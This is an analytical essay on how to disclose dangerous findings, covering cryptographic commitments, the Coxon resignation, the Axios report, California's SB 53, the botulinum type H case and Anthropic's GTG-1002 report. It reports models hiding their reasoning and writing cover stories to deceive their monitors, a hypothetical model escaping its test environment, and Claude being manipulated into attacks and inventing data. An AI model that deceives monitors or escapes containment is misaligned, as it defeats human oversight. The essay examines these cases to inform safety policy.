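Scientists once used anagrams for a similar purpose. In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence that stated his law of springs, so he could show that he had known the law in 1676. But the same letters can often form more than one sentence, so a less honest scientist might have picked whichever one turned out to be true.

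Modern commitments use a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. With a common one called SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code. A company that wants to commit to a secret finding would do the following:

1. Write the final text, m.
2. Generate a long string of random data, r, and add it to the text.
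3. Calculate the code c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function applied to both together.
4. Publish c somewhere with a reliable date, and keep r and m secret.
5. When the danger has passed, publish r and m. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

The random data stops people from working out the text by guessing. Suppose the company committed to the sentence "The model opened the vault in 12 of 40 attempts" without adding random data. A rival who guessed the wording could try every number from 0 to 40 and see which one gave the published code. A computer could test all 41 in a tiny fraction of a second. If the company adds 256 random bits, the rival would also have to guess those, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

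The company also can't realistically cheat by finding a second text with the same code. With SHA-256, the best general method of finding two matching texts takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

When the company reveals the text, the commitment proves that the text existed by the date of publication and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is complete, that the company wrote it, or that it is true, since a company could commit to invented test results as easily as to real ones.

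A company can also mislead people by making several commitments and revealing only the one that events have proved right. For example, it might commit to one report that a model is dangerous and another that it is safe. To prevent this, it should publicly list every commitment, each with a general title and a date for revealing it. Readers should be suspicious if it misses a date. An independent keeper could hold a copy of r and m in case the company loses them or refuses to publish them.

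A company could commit to each paragraph of a redacted report separately, with new random data each time. Once a weakness had been repaired, the company could reveal the paragraph describing it and keep the rest secret, and readers could check that the revealed paragraph was the original. A reviewer can include the codes in her attestation to show which text she approved. California requires companies to keep redacted passages for five years, and an investigator who had the codes could confirm that nobody had altered the passages.

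People who find flaws in software can also use commitments. A finder can commit to a description of a flaw, tell the manufacturer privately, and publish the description after the flaw is fixed. Users can then check that she knew about the flaw on the date she claimed. Until then, they have only her word that the flaw exists, because a commitment to nonsense would look the same.

An employee could do the same with her written warning about a planned test. If the test went wrong, she could prove that she had written the warning beforehand. She would need a separate record to prove that her managers had received it.

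### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof can do more than a commitment, because it shows that a precise statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them.

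If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which is red.

Cryptographers can produce such proofs for calculations done by computer. Someone who discovered a faster way to break a widely used code could, in principle, prove that her program gives the right answers within a stated number of steps, without revealing the program to attackers. Owners of computer systems would then know they had to replace the code sooner. This works because "gives the right answer within a million steps" is an exact mathematical claim.

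A company might be able to prove that a hidden model answered at least 80 of 100 hidden questions correctly, if it first committed to the model, the questions and the answers. Few claims about AI risk are this exact. Even with such a proof, readers would know only that the company had calculated the score honestly, not whether the questions measured anything dangerous, whether the company had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, or whether customers were using the same model. A company could make a dangerous model look safe by choosing a bad test and proving that the model scored poorly on it.

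The claim that a model could help a beginner make a weapon is even harder to prove, because it depends on what people do in a laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that researchers had calculated the uplift correctly from their records, but not that the records were genuine or that the participants were typical beginners.

Zero-knowledge proofs and similar tools also probably need to become more efficient at large calculations before companies can rely on them at scale, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents its owner can't read. A company could load its model into one, an evaluator could load her secret questions, and only the score would come out. This would suit an evaluator like SecureBio, which doesn't want developers to see its reserved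 questions. But enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and they leave the same doubt about whether the questions were any good, which a human reviewer can resolve by reading them.

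## What the public and regulators can do with an abstract warning

Most people hear about a danger from a news report or an employee's post, and have to decide what to do with the few facts it contains. Few will read an attestation or check a cryptographic commitment.

To decide which facts to include in a warning, a writer can identify the decision her readers face and look for the fewest facts that would change it. If a fact could be different and her readers would still make the same decision, she can leave it out.

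Members of the public mostly decide whether to support a law, put pressure on a politician or keep using a product. For these decisions, they need to know how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, when it could happen, who says so and what anyone is doing about it, but not the name of the test that revealed the danger. A voter who hears that an AI system could kill thousands of people may want a new law, but probably not if she learns that the chance is one in a billion or that the company will repair the fault tomorrow.

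A regulator can demand documents, question staff and sometimes stop a release. To use those powers, it has to know which system is dangerous, which threshold it crossed, which safeguard failed and whom to question. A warning that "a model at one of the big AI companies is out of control" might persuade a voter to support inspections, but an inspector wouldn't know where to go. The details a regulator needs don't explain how to cause harm, though some could help an attacker until the fault is fixed. An employee may therefore need to write one warning for the public and a more detailed one for the regulator.

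### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, that the announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

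Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In his view, he only said in public what AI researchers say in private. He mostly kept to the first two levels of detail, that a risk exists and how severe it is. He described future capabilities only in broad terms, such as systems that "can hack anything", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

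Readers could conclude from the post that at least some people who build these systems sincerely fear them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

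Hubinger gave the probability that Coxon had left out, but for a longer period. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of disaster before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. The risk may not be spread evenly, but a voter who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability would be crediting them with a forecast that neither made.

It is less clear how many of their colleagues agree. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Someone could make that request without expecting extinction. Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. That statement fits poorly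 with his general claim about "the people building AI".

Sincere fear is also only weak evidence that the fear is justified. Coxon disclosed no unpublished test results or incidents in his posts, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that competition would make it cut corners later. If a regulator had asked him which rule the company had broken, he probably could not have named one.

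Other employees have resigned with warnings that gave officials more to ask about. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists 11 earlier departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but gave no concrete examples. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought the company should have deliberated more about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and about weapons that kill without human authorisation. A legislator could ask OpenAI who approved the agreement and what they considered, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from the answer.

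Coxon's finances affect how much weight his warning deserves. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills he no longer had anything to gain by raising its valuation. This partly answers the suspicion that frightening claims about AI are meant to advertise its power. But he still holds shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he hadn't given them up, he answered, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Those shares give him little reason to exaggerate, though, because the limits he wants on AI development would probably lower their value.

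Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. That sharing may help explain why so many people saw the post, but it has little bearing on whether he was right.

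Within days of Coxon's post, the leaders of rival AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. The post wasn't the only cause, since the public already knew about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. It probably helped turn worry about these incidents into a public debate, without giving regulators much to investigate.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November Axios published another *Scoop* by Mills (2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people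 monitoring them.

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

| What readers need to know | Coxon's statement | The Axios report |
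|---|---|---|
| How severe | It could kill everyone | People may lose control of the models, with no estimate of the harm |
| How likely | No probability | No probability |
| When | By the end of the decade | Problems in internal tests already |
| Who says so | One named researcher | More than two dozen unnamed people |
| What is being done | Safety work that he considers inadequate | New safety requirements at OpenAI and a delay to training at Anthropic |
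| Which system | None | Unreleased models, without names |
| Which threshold | None | None |
| Which safeguard failed | None | Monitoring of models' written reasoning, in some cases |
| Whom to question | Two companies | Two companies |

The Axios report is more useful to a regulator because it describes a present problem and a type of safeguard that may not work. But it omits how often the models hid their reasoning and which company's models did so. Its phrase "many employees" could mean a majority or a few dozen people.

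The number of sources is also hard to interpret. Two dozen people would be strong evidence if each saw a different failure, but would add little to one good witness if they had all heard about the same test. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example starts with a 5% estimate that a model is dangerous, and each separate test failure is twice as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is not. The estimate rises to 9.5% if all the sources are describing one failure, just short of the 10% at which safeguards become worthwhile, and to 63% if they are describing five independent failures. A journalist could report how many separate events her sources described and how many of them had seen the evidence themselves. She could do this without revealing a method, and could usually keep both numbers rough enough to protect the sources.

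OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Readers can learn something from these replies about what the companies are doing, but neither company said how often its models had deceived their monitors.

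Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports Huang's view that such fears are a distraction and don't justify regulation, although he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe. He has a financial interest in AI developers' growth because his company sells them chips. His condition for a shutdown is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the models are unsafe without evidence that only the companies hold.

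Some legislators saw the report as a reason to get that evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until next year. A hearing is a sensible response to such an abstract warning. Legislators can justify one with much weaker evidence than they would need to ban a model, and witnesses could name the systems and safeguards in a closed session.

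### Why secret evidence can seem stronger than it is

A warning attributed to "people with access to secret models" may be more persuasive than its content deserves. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments on how people judge secret information about foreign policy.

In the first experiment, people gave more weight to information described as secret than to information described as public when they recommended a policy. In the second, people rated documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as higher in quality if they believed the documents had been secret. In the third, people thought better of other people's national security decisions if the decisions were based on secret information.

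Preferring secret information is sometimes sensible, because governments often classify things that are important and hard to find out. But secrecy doesn't make a report accurate, because an official can classify a bad guess as easily as a good one. The results may not fully apply to AI companies, since readers may trust a company's secrets less than a government's.

If people do react similarly, they may put too much trust in an employee who hints at frightening experiments, or in a company that cites confidential tests to reassure them. The laboratory game described earlier suggests that people aren't suspicious enough when someone says nothing, so a company may gain both from withholding bad results and from citing secret good ones.

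A writer can reduce this effect by saying what kind of secret evidence she has, since "I ran the test", "I read the results" and "a colleague told me about it" deserve very different amounts of trust. Readers can also ask whether the same claim would convince them if it came from a public source. Coxon's remark that executives "express fear privately" is evidence about what executives feel, but the secrecy doesn't make it better evidence about AI.

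### Giving each recipient different details

A regulator doesn't have to rely on what the public can safely see. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report three categories of information to different recipients:

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training methods, what customers use the model for | Government |
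| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards and internal reviews | Government, other developers and independent experts |

Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it, so that no company could learn from its rivals' mistakes while hiding its own. The government could send reports on cyberattacks to one agency and reports on biology to another. Each agency would need to be able to protect, understand and act on the information, and be independent enough to do so impartially. An agency that can't understand a detailed report gains little from it, and every copy adds to the risk of a leak.

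The mitigations category includes cases where a company's internal procedures failed or the company never adopted them, so it would cover a monitor that nobody switched on. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't clearly cover that case.

The division protects trade secrets better than it protects the public. A description of a model's training data would go only to the government, but evidence that the model could help develop weapons would also go to rival companies and outside experts. The experts would need very good information security, but many could work without the most dangerous details. A regulator that adopted the proposal should add a separate limit for hazardous information, such as the Forum's tiers.

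Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable improvement. If a company can choose the category, it has a reason to call the technique a development secret and keep it from everyone except the government.

### Models that companies use internally

The models in the Axios report were unreleased, so many rules about release wouldn't apply to them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes what companies should report about the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's computer systems. The proposal also covers models that customers can use, because a public model may have much more freedom and access inside the company.

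One proposal for disclosure by AI companies sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. For example, a company could tell everyone that its models write code and training data, but tell only an auditor where in its training process this happens. It could report benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

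Several of the proposed questions would help a regulator follow up the Axios report:

1. Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
2. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
3. Has the company tried to get a model to consistently fool its monitors?
4. How does the model do on tests of whether its written reasoning is reliable?
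5. What will the company do if it sees worrying behaviour?

Charnock and colleagues would give details about a model's autonomy only to trusted outsiders. But a rough public answer to the first question, such as "usually hours", would reveal little to a rival and would help voters judge how much people still supervise the model. The third question needs more care. A company can safely say that it ran such a test and how often the model succeeded, but explaining how it succeeded might help a person or another model get past the same monitor.

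Even a summary can have side effects. If a company announces that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such figures in a less revealing form, or sharing them only with regulators and with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can use the private details well. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't have fixed them if it had been told only that its monitoring was imperfect, but voters didn't need the details.

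California already collects some of this information through confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, describing the risks from internal use of their models. SB 53 limits access within the Office to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from the public records law.

This confidentiality lets companies be frank, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what companies should disclose about their internal use. A company could therefore answer all five questions above or write only a page of reassurance.

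The public also learns less from the internal-use summaries than from other reports under the law. From 2027, the law requires yearly anonymised totals for critical safety incidents and employees' reports, but not for these summaries. The Office could at least publish how many summaries it received and how many described a model that had crossed one of its developer's thresholds. Neither figure would identify a company if enough companies reported.

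### What an employee's report must contain in California

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer also can't use a contract to stop her from making a protected report. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Reports to journalists or the general public aren't covered, so this part of the law wouldn't protect an employee for speaking to Axios.

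She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by the same 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as before, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

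An abstract report could easily fail to meet the danger standard. Suppose an employee writes, "Our models are becoming too powerful to control, and management isn't listening." This may be true, but it doesn't identify an activity, a kind of catastrophe or a reason to expect one. A court might decide that her fear was substantial but that she hadn't described a specific danger.

She could write instead: "Next week the company will let its newest model work on live computer systems for three days. The monitor that should stop it isn't ready. The model left its test environment in four of 20 attempts, and I believe it could attack a hospital network and seriously injure more than 50 people." This is much more likely to meet the standard, and it still doesn't explain how the model got out. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief, but not proof that the disaster would happen.

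An employee who knows that her company skipped a test required by its published safety framework can report the violation without showing that anyone is likely to die. Process failures like this are therefore often easier to report legally, as well as safer to disclose.

Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports this way needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, and the company must update her monthly on its investigation. If she sues the company for punishing her over a protected report, she must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

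The public records exemption covers employees' reports too, so an employee can tell the attorney general more than she could tell a newspaper. But state officials may pass her report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering the risks. She should therefore leave out the dangerous method at first and offer to explain it to an investigator if necessary.

Coxon's statement would fit these protections poorly. He worked on pretraining rather than safety, posted his warning publicly, and described no broken rule. He also needed the protections less, because he revealed no secrets and had already resigned. The Axios sources probably took a greater risk. Other California whistleblower law protects employees outside the covered group who report violations to the authorities, but a general fear about the future is not a violation.

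### A federal test with unpublished standards

Most of the warnings and reports above leave out evidence but use standards readers can look up. The White House has also kept its standards secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to open their most advanced models to federal officials as much as 30 days ahead of release, though companies can refuse. CBS News reported that the administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it the week Coxon resigned. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part.

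OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". Readers can't tell from this whether Astra passed, or whether a model can fail. A capability threshold at least has a published definition.

Even an announcement that a model had passed would be hard to use. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and the government's test passes 99% of safe ones. If the test also passes 95% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 4.8%. If it passes 10% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would want to know what share of dangerous models the test passes.

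The case for secrecy rests on national security. A column in Semafor argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, including new cyber capabilities it could use for attack or defence. Publishing exactly which abilities the government looks for could reveal what it can do and what it fears. The column also argues that researchers don't yet know how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable safety test to hide. A company that knew the exact questions could also train its model to do well on them.

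The same column sets out the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy gives people little confidence in the government's ability to protect them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

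The security argument justifies withholding the test questions and some of the results, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the whole framework. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies under review know more about the standards than the people the review should protect. The government could publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the level at which it becomes concerned, the models it has reviewed and what it does when it finds a problem. If that level were too sensitive to publish, an independent reviewer with security clearance could read the framework and say publicly whether a dangerous model could fail it.

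## What researchers and defenders lose without the method

A regulator can often act on a warning without knowing how the harm would happen. But a scientist who doubts the warning has to see how its authors reached their conclusion, and someone who protects a hospital's computers has to know what an attack looks like. They need extra detail for four purposes:

1. **Checking the claim.** Another team has to repeat the work, or at least examine it closely enough to find a mistake.
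2. **Comparing results.** Researchers have to know whether two findings measured the same thing, which readers of the virology-test scores could easily get wrong.
3. **Building a defence.** A laboratory developing a treatment may need the germ itself, and a security team needs to know what traces an intruder leaves.
4. **Knowing when the danger has passed.** Somebody has to test whether a remedy works and tell everyone who is still taking precautions.

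### A toxin that nobody else could test

Botulinum toxin, made by a bacterium, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013 Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and their colleagues, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, announced the first new type of the toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and called it type H. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, none of the seven antitoxins they got from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) neutralised it in mice.

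Lewis and colleagues describe how the team kept this toxin's sequence out of public databases to avoid helping someone make a weapon. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires researchers to deposit sequences there, but its editors made an exception and planned to publish this one once an antitoxin existed.

The CDC had already waited two years to test the claim. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the agency first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from health, defence and law enforcement agencies. Leonard Smith, an Army scientist who was there, recalled that everyone from the government seemed to want the strain so they could find out whether existing treatments worked. That September Michael Kurilla, a biodefence official, told Arnon by email that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks remained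 unproductive. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

Other specialists couldn't check the claim either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence after the papers appeared, and said that even part of it would have improved diagnostic tests around the world. He told NPR that Arnon suggested he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, asked for the strain or the sequence and got neither.

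Arnon worked for a state agency, and he warned the journal's editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. He also feared hackers, so his team kept the sequence off its hard drives. But these risks don't explain why he kept the strain for so long from federal scientists whose job was to prepare for such a toxin.

### What the retest found

Less than a year after the CDC received the strain, NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against the toxin, a natural hybrid of two known types. The immune system recognised it by a part very similar to type A. Susan Maslanka of the CDC and her colleagues published the full results in June 2015, in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*. They found that existing type A antitoxins, including those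 in products doctors already used, completely eliminated the new toxin's effects.

Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team had tried an older military antitoxin. It may have been weaker than the licensed product her group used, though she called this a guess. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that antitoxins neutralise the hybrid less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. This fits her guess and means that the California team had noticed a real difference, even though its main warning was wrong.

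If the CDC had received the strain at the end of 2011 and taken the same 11 months, it would have had the answer almost a year before the papers appeared. Instead, officials didn't know whether their stockpiled antitoxins would work, and researchers worked on a new antitoxin for a toxin that existing ones could stop. Scientists also had to work out the genetic sequence a second time. California's health department said there was no immediate threat, so the delay may have harmed no patients. But in an outbreak, doctors would have had to decide whether to trust a treatment that, according to the only published research, would fail.

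The case also shows that a condition for releasing information can be met without anyone knowing. The editors were waiting for an antitoxin that already existed, but nobody could find this out without the strain. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after hearing about the CDC's early results. By then, outside researchers had waited 14 months. A promise to release information "when a defence exists" should therefore name someone who has the material and will test the defences.

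A fixed release date would have limited how long the sequence could be withheld. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed that releasing it immediately was too risky, but suggested publishing the whole paper after a year or two. The geneticist Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, later proposed giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or attaching a clause that required its eventual release.

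The team could also have said nothing until an antitoxin was ready. Ron Fouchier, whose own bird flu paper had caused trouble, asked, "Why rush now?" The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, told the journalist Helen Branswell that the finding was important enough for other scientists to know about. Hooper had the better argument, because publication brought the claim to people who could see what was wrong with it.

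### What outsiders noticed

In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) found several weaknesses without having the strain or the sequence. The strain produced a large amount of a familiar toxin and a small amount of the new one, so it was hard to tell which had killed the mice. It was also unclear whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked. Johnson thought the published results already suggested that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of two known types.

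Johnson was right about the hybrid, and Maslanka's guess about a weak antitoxin later pointed to the kind of problem Johnson suspected. He could raise these doubts because the team had published its animal experiments and named the antitoxins it used, details that would have been little help in making a weapon. But he could not settle the doubts without the strain.

Readers without his expertise depended on a false assurance. An editorial published with the papers said that a committee representing branches of the US government had reviewed and approved their submission. Seven months later, the journal published a correction from the US health department, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, in which Korch (2014) wrote that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California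 health department admitted that it had wrongly told journalists that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld. A statement from the officials themselves would have prevented the confusion.

### The espionage report without indicators

Computer security teams had a similar complaint about a warning from Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that Anthropic had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

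Anthropic described the stages of the attack and the general kinds of tools involved, but published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of a particular attacker, such as the addresses of the computers an attack came from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can infer it was a victim of the same campaign if it finds the same traces in its own systems. Without these indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them.

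The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them, CyberScoop reported. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

The missing indicators mattered because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It notified the organisations it knew were affected, but the group could have attacked others with different tools. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, so banning the group's accounts may not have removed every intruder. A victim Anthropic didn't know about would have needed the indicators to discover the intrusion.

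Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied that the company had shared indicators privately. This may have protected many people, since a security company can check the systems of all its customers. But the published report said only that Anthropic had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations. It could have added that indicators existed, what kinds of organisation had them and how others could request them.

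### Which missing facts were hazardous

Some of the omissions protected the public, while others made the report harder to use for no obvious security benefit.

| Missing fact | Risk of publishing it | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The exact instructions that deceived Claude | High until Anthropic can reliably block them | Share them with people who can improve safeguards |
| The victims' names | Other attackers might target systems that are still weak | Tell the victims and the authorities |
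| Indicators of compromise | The group could learn which of its traces to change | Share them privately first, then publish them |
| How Anthropic identified the group | Full details could help the group hide next time | Describe the general kinds of evidence |
| The exact number of break-ins | Almost none | Publish it |
| How Anthropic calculated "80% to 90%" | Almost none | Publish it |

Indicators are the hardest case, because the attackers read public reports too. But Anthropic had banned GTG-1002's accounts in September, so the group already knew that something had gone wrong, and keeping the indicators secret in November offered less advantage. The US government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage. Anthropic may have had a particular reason to withhold its own, but it didn't give one in the report.

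Without an exact number of break-ins, the threat was harder to judge. SC Media took "a handful" to mean three to five organisations, or about 10% to 17% of the targets. It said such a low rate could mean either that the targets' defences worked well or that the AI was less capable than it sounded. It noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding.

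The estimate of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret too. Anthropic said it based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, but didn't say what it counted as a unit of work. In one of its examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and people for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, compared with the 10% to 20% that Anthropic estimated overall. The figures may be compatible, but a researcher comparing this campaign with a later one wouldn't know what to measure.

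Anthropic has since made such comparisons easier. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein matched real attacks to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques that defenders use. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. A security team can use this to see which techniques AI-assisted attackers favour and whether its own monitoring covers them.

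MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the GTG-1002 campaign. The entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it makes the case easier to look up but doesn't independently confirm it. A list of techniques can't replace indicators, because many groups use the same techniques.

### What evaluators can nearly always publish

Following the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* would have prevented several of these gaps. The guidance, hosted on a Canadian government website, is part of a series by government bodies that test advanced AI. It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should publish the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest.

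The guidance concerns tests of AI models, but most of it also applies to an incident. The table adds a baseline. The guidance doesn't include one in its minimum, but it does recommend telling readers how a model's results compare with those of other models.

| Item | What an evaluator can publish | What Anthropic published about GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, and the users or attackers it concerns | A warning to help others strengthen their defences |
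| Design | What the evaluator measured, how, and how much people checked automated scoring | The stages of the attack, but no clear unit for the AI's share of the work |
| Sample | The number of cases and where they came from | About 30 targets, seen only through the use of Claude |
| Baseline | Results for other models, or for people without AI | An earlier case in which people directed more of the work |
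| Uncertainty | A margin of error for each important figure | A range for the AI's share, but only "a handful" of break-ins |
| Limits | What the results can't show, and who has an interest in them | Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data |

The last entry is among the most useful in Anthropic's report. The attackers had to check what Claude told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Publishing this made the warning less frightening and more accurate.

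Uncertainty is especially important when researchers compare results. The guidance gives the example of a model answering 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. If the models answered separate sets of 100 questions, they would have to differ by about ten percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions each, four points would be enough.

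The guidance on what to withhold, and from whom, resembles the Frontier Model Forum's three tiers. When the evaluation questions themselves are dangerous, the guidance also recommends explaining how the evaluators wrote and validated them.

### Whether vetted experts are enough

The toxin case is good evidence for leaving dangerous details to vetted experts. The CDC and its partners at the University of Wisconsin settled the question under strict American rules for handling dangerous germs, and they didn't need the sequence to be public. Keim thought the journal was right to publish the warning without it, but he complained that other qualified laboratories could have received the strain sooner, and the sequence in confidence. Even Johnson, the outsider who found the weaknesses, ran a high-security laboratory and had his work on these toxins reviewed for possible misuse.

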